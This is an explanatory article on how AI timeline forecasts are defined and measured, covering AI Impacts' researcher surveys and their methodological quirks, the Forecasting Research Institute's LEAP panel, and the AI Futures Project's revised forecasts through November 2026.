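# Awareness of rapid AI progress and concern about AI timelines among experts, policymakers and the public

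## What are AI timelines, and how are beliefs about them measured?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a set of probabilities over years, for instance a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The single date quoted in headlines is usually the year in which the probability passes 50%. Researchers have made such forecasts since at least the 1970s, but for most of that time few people outside the field took notice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved within five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Governments, investors and AI companies now have to decide how much weight to give these forecasts, which depends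 on what exactly the forecasters are predicting and how their beliefs were measured.

### What the forecasts are about

The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this among many competing definitions. It also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The term once covered physical work too, such as making coffee or fixing a car. According to *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* in Science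 News, most of the field narrowed the term to work at a computer when robotics fell behind, and later to the economically valuable part of that work.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) starts from psychology instead. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides these abilities into ten cognitive domains, and adapts human tests to score each one. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. OpenAI has since replaced both models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system that is excellent in some domains and poor in others fails this test, which requires parity across all ten, but could still pass OpenAI's.

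Forecasters need a stricter definition, because someone must eventually decide whether AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, sets four conditions for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice charity, criticises these conditions as both too strict and too loose, because they include robotic skills, which a system could lack and still do most office jobs, but omit the ability to work on a long project, which it would need for those jobs.

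AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the group's 2023 survey, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. "Every task" sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work such as wiring a house. The survey also asks about full automation of labour, the point when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Such definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI correctly in their summary, but in a later chapter they present the same result with a weaker definition, doing most human professions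 as well as a typical person, which comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2016 about AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also makes the fair criticism that nobody has said what would count as comparable.

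Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The most discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Specialists still use the term in different senses, as the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) found at a meeting of AI safety researchers that October, described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense, and soon had to ask what counted as the process. Under a broad definition, in which AI only speeds up some of the steps and humans do the rest, it is already under way. A stricter definition would limit humans to supplying hardware and approving proposals.

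### Same technology, different dates

Sarma and colleagues give an example of how much predicted dates can differ because of definitions. A researcher predicts "AGI by 2030", and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, and they may even expect the same events, because the researcher is dating when a capability first exists and the economist is dating its effect on society, which follows a long period of deployment. For example, a company could have a system in its laboratory in 2030 that can do most office work. For some years only its staff and a few customers might use it, while lawyers argue over liability and other firms rebuild their procedures, and employment figures might hardly move before 2045.

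How long that period lasts is uncertain. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A capable enough AI might also help with its own deployment, so electrification may be a poor guide.

This does not resolve every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

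### Expectation, worry and attention

"Concern about AI timelines" can mean at least three different things: expecting powerful AI soon, worrying about it, and paying attention to it. A biochemist might expect AGI by 2029 and look forward to it because she thinks it will cure the disease she studies. Her brother might not expect it before 2070 but still fear it, because he thinks nobody will be able to control it and his children will be alive to see it. A poll would count her as the more concerned if it asked about dates, and him if it asked about fear. Both might still pay no attention to the subject when they vote.

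In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the group that expected the fastest AI progress was also the most hopeful about AI's effects. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among the public. The institute also asked whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, and 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public said yes. These comparisons between groups don't show whether, within each group, people who expect faster progress are also more hopeful.

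Pollsters use the term salience for how much an issue is on people's minds compared with others, and it needs to be measured separately from concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. A month later, Gallup's Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. These results are compatible, because someone asked about AI and extinction may well say it is worrying, then name grocery prices when asked what matters most.

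Online view counts also measure attention, but more crudely. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared three posts in which departing AI company staff gave similar warnings. One drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, another about 1 million in February 2026, and a third more than 100 million in September 2026. The argument had changed much less than the size of the audience. Lichtenberg argues that reach is no evidence that a warning is true, because repeated exposure can make true and false claims equally seem plausible. View counts also don't show how many viewers agreed with the warning.

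People's beliefs about AI timelines don't determine how they behave. Conitzer describes AI researchers who say that AI will surely surpass humans in every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before.

### Ways of finding out

To survey published researchers, surveyors list a defined group, such as everyone with a paper at certain conferences in the past year, and write to all of them or a random sample. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves of all respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. Such a survey can describe the views of a profession, which a collection of predictions by famous people cannot. The average hides wide disagreement, since individual answers ranged from the next few years to centuries away. The respondents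 know AI, but nothing suggests that they are unusually good at forecasting.

Two such surveys taken years apart reach largely different people, so their results may differ because different people replied. A panel surveys the same people each time. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, 264 of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these increases reflect changes of mind, which were mostly small. However, panels can be small, either because people drop out or because there were few to begin with. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that reached 49 researchers who had answered an HLMI question three years earlier. Their forecasts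 had not changed significantly, but with 49 people only a large change would have been detectable.

The public has no membership list, so pollsters draw a random sample of adults and weight it to match the population. Only this method can support claims such as "most Americans think". However, the sample includes people who have never considered the question, and some of them make up an answer on the spot.

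Interviews can show what people mean by their answers, but not what share of a group holds a view. Testing new questions in conversations with AI researchers and students led Grace and colleagues to suspect that some respondents take "full automation of labour" to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, although the question defines it differently.

### Who answers, and what they hear

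Selection bias distorts survey results when the people who answer differ from the group they are supposed to represent. Of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted, 15% took part. If those who consider AI very important were more likely to reply, the results would overrepresent their views. The team kept the invitation vague about the subject, offered $50 for taking part, and looked for signs of this bias but found no large one. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the 85% who didn't take part hold similar views to those who did.

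Selection bias also arises before a survey is sent out, because people who believe that AGI is near choose to work on it. 80,000 Hours notes that the leaders of AI companies have this bias and also a reason to talk up their product. Academics are less affected by this selection, but they see less of the next generation of systems.

The signatories of an open letter are entirely self-selected. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed one that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That figure doesn't show what share of the people invited to sign did so, since 1,100 would be a majority of 2,000 people but only about one in eighteen of 20,000. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, feared for their jobs or disliked one sentence in it, and the letter had no way to record opposition. The Center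 for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered both this letter and another from that summer, which argued for the importance of open-weight models that anyone may download and run. Each could have collected thousands of names without showing what share of the profession agreed with either. An open letter can show that particular people will publicly put their names to a view, which an anonymous survey cannot. The July signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

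A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They assigned the versions at random, so the two halves should have held the same opinions. Respondents put the 50% point 17 years away when answering the first version and 34 years away when answering the second. The researchers do not know which estimate is more accurate and gave them equal weight.

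Forecasts differ even more between tasks and occupations. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, although an occupation would seem to be a bundle of tasks. The order of the questions may have contributed, since respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs before full automation. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

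The answer options in a survey can affect the results as much as the wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one question was flawed because it described three speeds of progress up to 2030, and the slowest already amounted to AGI or nearly so. If so, respondents who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. Comparing dates from differently worded questions is therefore unreliable. A change in the answers to an identical question between two years is much better evidence that beliefs have shifted.

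According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), polling on AI timelines goes back to 1972, when Donald Michie surveyed the audience of a lecture series in London. Most of them thought human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. The first large survey of AI researchers followed in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two widely signed open letters on AI safety appeared in 2023. The main surge in public attention began in September 2026, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

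## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI, and how has the answer moved?

AI Impacts has run the longest-running series of surveys on this question, asking published AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results under the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but this appears to be a mistake, since 2,778 people answered the 2023 survey.

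AI Impacts lists no round after 2024, so even these answers are about two years old. Researchers have since taken part in other surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could favour that policy whether they expect human-level AI in 2030 or in 2060, so the result doesn't show what timelines the respondents expect.

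The 2023 survey's forecasts are the easiest to examine because AI Impacts published the anonymised answers, which others can reanalyse. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and of full automation of labour by 2116, 48 years earlier. They answered in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these dates reflect the field's past views.

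### Who answered, and what changed

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. About 1,600 addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459, 2,778 answered at least one question, a 15% response rate that critics of the survey often mention. The rate in 2022 was 17%.

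The team decided to pay everyone $50 after a small experiment. It drew two random groups of 1,003 researchers, offered money to only one, and compared how many in each group replied.

The survey assigned some questions at random, so most respondents saw only some of them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, according to Grace (2025) in *FAQ*, which was responding to readers who thought the smaller numbers meant that people had skipped questions they disliked. Even the most skipped question, about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, was answered by 90% of those who saw it.

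| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between them, in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* took place between the surveys in the first two columns, but it doesn't belong in the series. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

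Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI moved by only one year. The expected wait shrank from about 45 years to about 37, mostly because time had passed. Over the next fourteen months, the wait fell to 24 years. The expected date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later by 2022 and then 48 years earlier.

The new venues could have produced the jump in 2023 if researchers who publish there were more bullish about AI progress. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. They also tested whether chance could explain the change, using the respondents who had named years for given probabilities. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would appear in about 1 in 10,000 surveys, and a difference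 as large as the one for full automation in about 1 in 200. The shift was therefore almost certainly real, but its cause is less clear. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and two famous open letters on AI safety came out and governments began to discuss regulation, but nobody asked respondents what had changed their minds.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less. Respondents also estimated when AI would manage 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment-processing website and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a hit artist's. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Part of the contrast with HLMI's 13-year shift is a matter of scale, since one year is a fifth of a five-year wait and 13 years is about a third of a 37-year wait.

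The comparison with 2016 is stranger, because forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks that go back that far had moved later by the recent surveys, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier. Some of this is unavoidable. If respondents in 2016 expected a machine to manage something by 2021 and it didn't, respondents in 2023 could only give a later date. Forecasts for three of the four occupations in the survey (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson) also moved later after 2016, while the forecast for AI researcher moved earlier. The surveys therefore don't show a general, steady shift towards earlier dates, because the shift is mainly in the HLMI question and most of it happened in one year.

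Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% thought it had been faster in the first.

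### How three answers become a date

The year 2047 is when the average of all the respondents' curves passes 50%. No respondent was shown that date, and few can have named it. The analysts produced each curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard type of probability curve, to the respondent's three pairs of year and probability.

An invented example shows the effect of the averaging. Amir thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of being feasible within 5 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 35. Beth's answers are 6, 20 and 45 years. Carlo is sure that machines won't be able to do plumbing or surgery for a very long time, and his answers are 60, 200 and 450 years. Gamma curves fitted to these answers give roughly the following probabilities.

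| | Own 50% point | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 15 years | 65% | 82% |
| Beth | 20 years | 50% | 68% |
| Carlo | 200 years | 1% | 2% |
| Average | | 39% | 51% |

Beth's 50% point, 20 years, is the middle of the three. But the averaged curve has only reached 39% by year 20, because Carlo's forecast adds almost nothing by then, and it passes 50% a little after year 27. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical respondent expects HLMI in 20 years or that the group's combined forecast is 27 years, and readers would think the two reports disagreed.

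If someone who expected HLMI next year replaced Carlo, the combined date would instead be earlier than the median individual date.

This method limits the effect of extreme answers. If Carlo said 2,000 years instead of 200, the combined date would move by less than a year, because Carlo's probability for the next few decades is already close to zero and cannot go below it. The mean of the three 50% points, by contrast, would rise from 78 years to 678. In the real data, when researchers named the number of years until full automation of labour was 50% likely, half of them said 70 or fewer, but a few gave such large numbers that the mean was about 784,000 years.

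### The seventy-year gap

Respondents in all three surveys expected full automation of labour to become feasible more than sixty years after HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time because jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why there is such a gap.

None of the explanations is fully convincing. An expected catastrophe could explain the later date, since only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science, but it would have to delay AI by decades. People who got the full-automation question also never saw the sentence ruling out disruption, so it is unclear why its absence would have influenced them. Respondents may instead have been dating when employers would actually replace their workers, but then they expected firms to keep hiring people for about seventy years after machines could do any job more cheaply. Some firms might do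 so for a while, but seventy years seems too long.

The preceding questions seem a better explanation. Just before the question on full automation, respondents dated the four named occupations, then had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. Someone who has just decided that, say, judges or nursery teachers won't be automatable until 2120 can hardly then say that every occupation will be automatable by 2050. People who got the HLMI question had no such job in mind. They had been considering tasks from the list of 39, all but six of which were at least 50% likely within ten years on the combined forecasts. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well specified, whereas a job includes dealing with whatever comes up.

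If that is right, many researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the questionnaire had just made them think about. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a stable belief about when machines will surpass people shouldn't depend so heavily on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which is consistent with this explanation. Their daily work is on other problems, such as making image models cheaper to train.

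Another reason 2116 is the weaker of the two dates is that it relies partly on extrapolation. Half the people who got the full-automation question gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, with a mean of about 25% at 50 years. For these respondents, everything after 2073 comes from the shape of the fitted curve. This type of curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it also turns "probably never" into a very late date. It would be safer to read 2116 as "not this century, if at all" than as a forecast for the 2110s.

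The series still has some value. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, though they present theirs as one piece of evidence among several and warn that experts often forecast their own subject badly. Any peculiarities in the HLMI question were also there in 2022, so they cannot explain why the predicted date moved 13 years earlier.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

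AI Impacts' published date of 2047 also combines answers to two versions of the HLMI question. The 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) when respondents named years and 34 years away (about 2057) when they gave probabilities.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports researchers' raw answers, before any curve fitting. Among those who named years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The median answers therefore put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 50% in the half of researchers who named years, but at 30% in the half who gave probabilities.

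It is unclear why this happens. People asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that a cautious expert should spread the probability out and hold some back. People asked when HLMI will be 90% likely have to name a year, and 50 years may sound like plenty. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in answers about more familiar subjects. For retail salespeople, the typical respondent asked for probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%, but about 85% of those asked for years thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

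The effect is large, but it cannot explain the change over time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 figure for both versions combined, 37 years.

### Reworking the 2023 answers

Adamczewski also asked how much the results depend on choices the original analysts made after collecting the answers, such as fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually misses the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which removed nearly all of the respondent's doubt. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

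How people's forecasts are combined matters far more. Adamczewski took the median probability in each year, where Grace and colleagues took the mean. For Amir, Beth and Carlo, the median gives Beth's 20 years instead of 27. Adamczewski also treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of the same question and combined them, with equal weight, into one forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
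|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 in the middle row comes from respondents like Carlo, whose curves keep the mean below 80% for centuries. The combined forecast in the bottom row is much narrower because it uses the median, which these respondents don't affect once a majority is confident. The respondents and their individual levels of certainty are the same in both rows.

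Adamczewski is very unsure whether the median is better than the mean, and only moderately confident that the two questions should be merged, so we can't conclude that 2073 was the true answer and 2047 an error. The argument against merging is that if respondents take "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different things, a date halfway between describes neither. The argument for it is that readers will remember a single number anyway, and if they can choose between 2047 and 2116 they will choose the one that suits them. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and of those, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

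Adamczewski is most confident in a simple improvement, showing how far apart the respondents are. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the average curve that showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A casual reader could easily have mistaken it for the range of expert opinion, but it shrank when more people answered, however much they disagreed. For the merged question, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave a chance close to 0% and another close to 100%, so an average of 50% may describe almost nobody. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, so Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

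For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become possible between 2048 and 2103. This range represents what researchers said in 2023 more fairly than the single date of 2047. Comparing later surveys with the older dates also requires checking how the dates were calculated, because AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's new code for future surveys. That change of method alone could move the headline date by decades, even if researchers' views stayed the same.

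## Why do other forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2050?

Forecasts made in the same year can differ by decades. In spring 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. That February, a group of AI safety leaders had given 2033 for a similar milestone. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed its development. Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions. The 2050 date, for instance, assumes that AGI arrives this century.

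### The expert panel and its date of 2050

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for three years. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public the same questions. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights the public group's answers to match the US population, but this may not correct for their unusual engagement.

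Each round of questions, or wave, has a theme. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, covered AGI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes.

On the AGI question, panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute's demanding definition sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

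The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The chance of that is 80%, and if it happens, the chance that AGI arrives by 2050 is 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057, which is the date to compare with other groups' unconditional medians.

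Even 2057 is approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Suppose Dina gives a 99% chance of AGI this century and expects it in 2035, Emil gives 80% and expects it in 2080, and Farah gives 50% and expects it in 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, and combining them as before gives a 40% chance by 2050. But Farah's own chance by 2050 is 25%, and if Emil's is 10% and Dina's is 85%, the median of the three is also 25%. Measuring this error for LEAP would require the individual answers.

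The wording may also push the date later, because a majority of panelists might take some years to accept that AGI had arrived. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary describes the milestone as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

### Rising expectations and a puzzling slowdown

The small rise in AI's expected impact by 2040 also comes from this wave. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast on the ten-level scale, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The share of experts who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The public's mean forecast barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

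The groups disagreed more sharply about software tasks. Their median forecasts for when AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public. These are forecasts of AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this time horizon.

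The experts' date of 2030 is hard to reconcile with their forecast for the end of 2026. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, then take at least three years to do so again. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts may have expected obstacles to slow the trend soon, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

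### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave presented experts with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, the three scenarios that a critic had faulted for starting too high. Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute initially misreported the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

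Two forecasters can give the same answer when asked what share of a panel will call progress rapid, yet disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose Gita is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid whatever happens. She should answer 20%. Hugo, who thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, might also answer 20%.

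Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had asked about other panelists' choices so that it could score the answers in 2030, which it couldn't do with opinions about whether progress had been rapid. It is still unclear what respondents thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, so the 23% is best left out of comparisons with other forecasts. Wave 8's AGI question also depends on the panel's future judgment, but it asked directly for a probability.

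### The *AI 2027* authors change their minds

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved later and then earlier again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title as a forecast. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a year or two before it.

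Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median AGI date of 2031 when it came out. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035, after early results from a new model. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalled that opinion in the AI world had also shifted back toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025, after short timelines had become popular early in the year following OpenAI's first reasoning models.

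The AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of December in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length the group thought sufficient for an Automated Coder. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers reported that the group had delayed its predictions, but the AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these reports contained substantial errors.

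| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By April, new AI models had kept the time horizon growing quickly (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. They also gave some weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner, and to their own comparison of events with the 2025 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026)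 had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development and gives an earlier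 date.

The calculation depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which the forecasters thought was probably too high. If we keep Kokotajlo's other two numbers, a current uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029 and 4 gives autumn 2027.

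The authors had not been clear, even among themselves, whether their dates allowed for government intervention or other deliberate delays. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, states that they now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates are conditional, like LEAP's 2050, but on a different assumption.

### November 2026

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff examined confidential evidence inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

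Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the fastest, had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also saw a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

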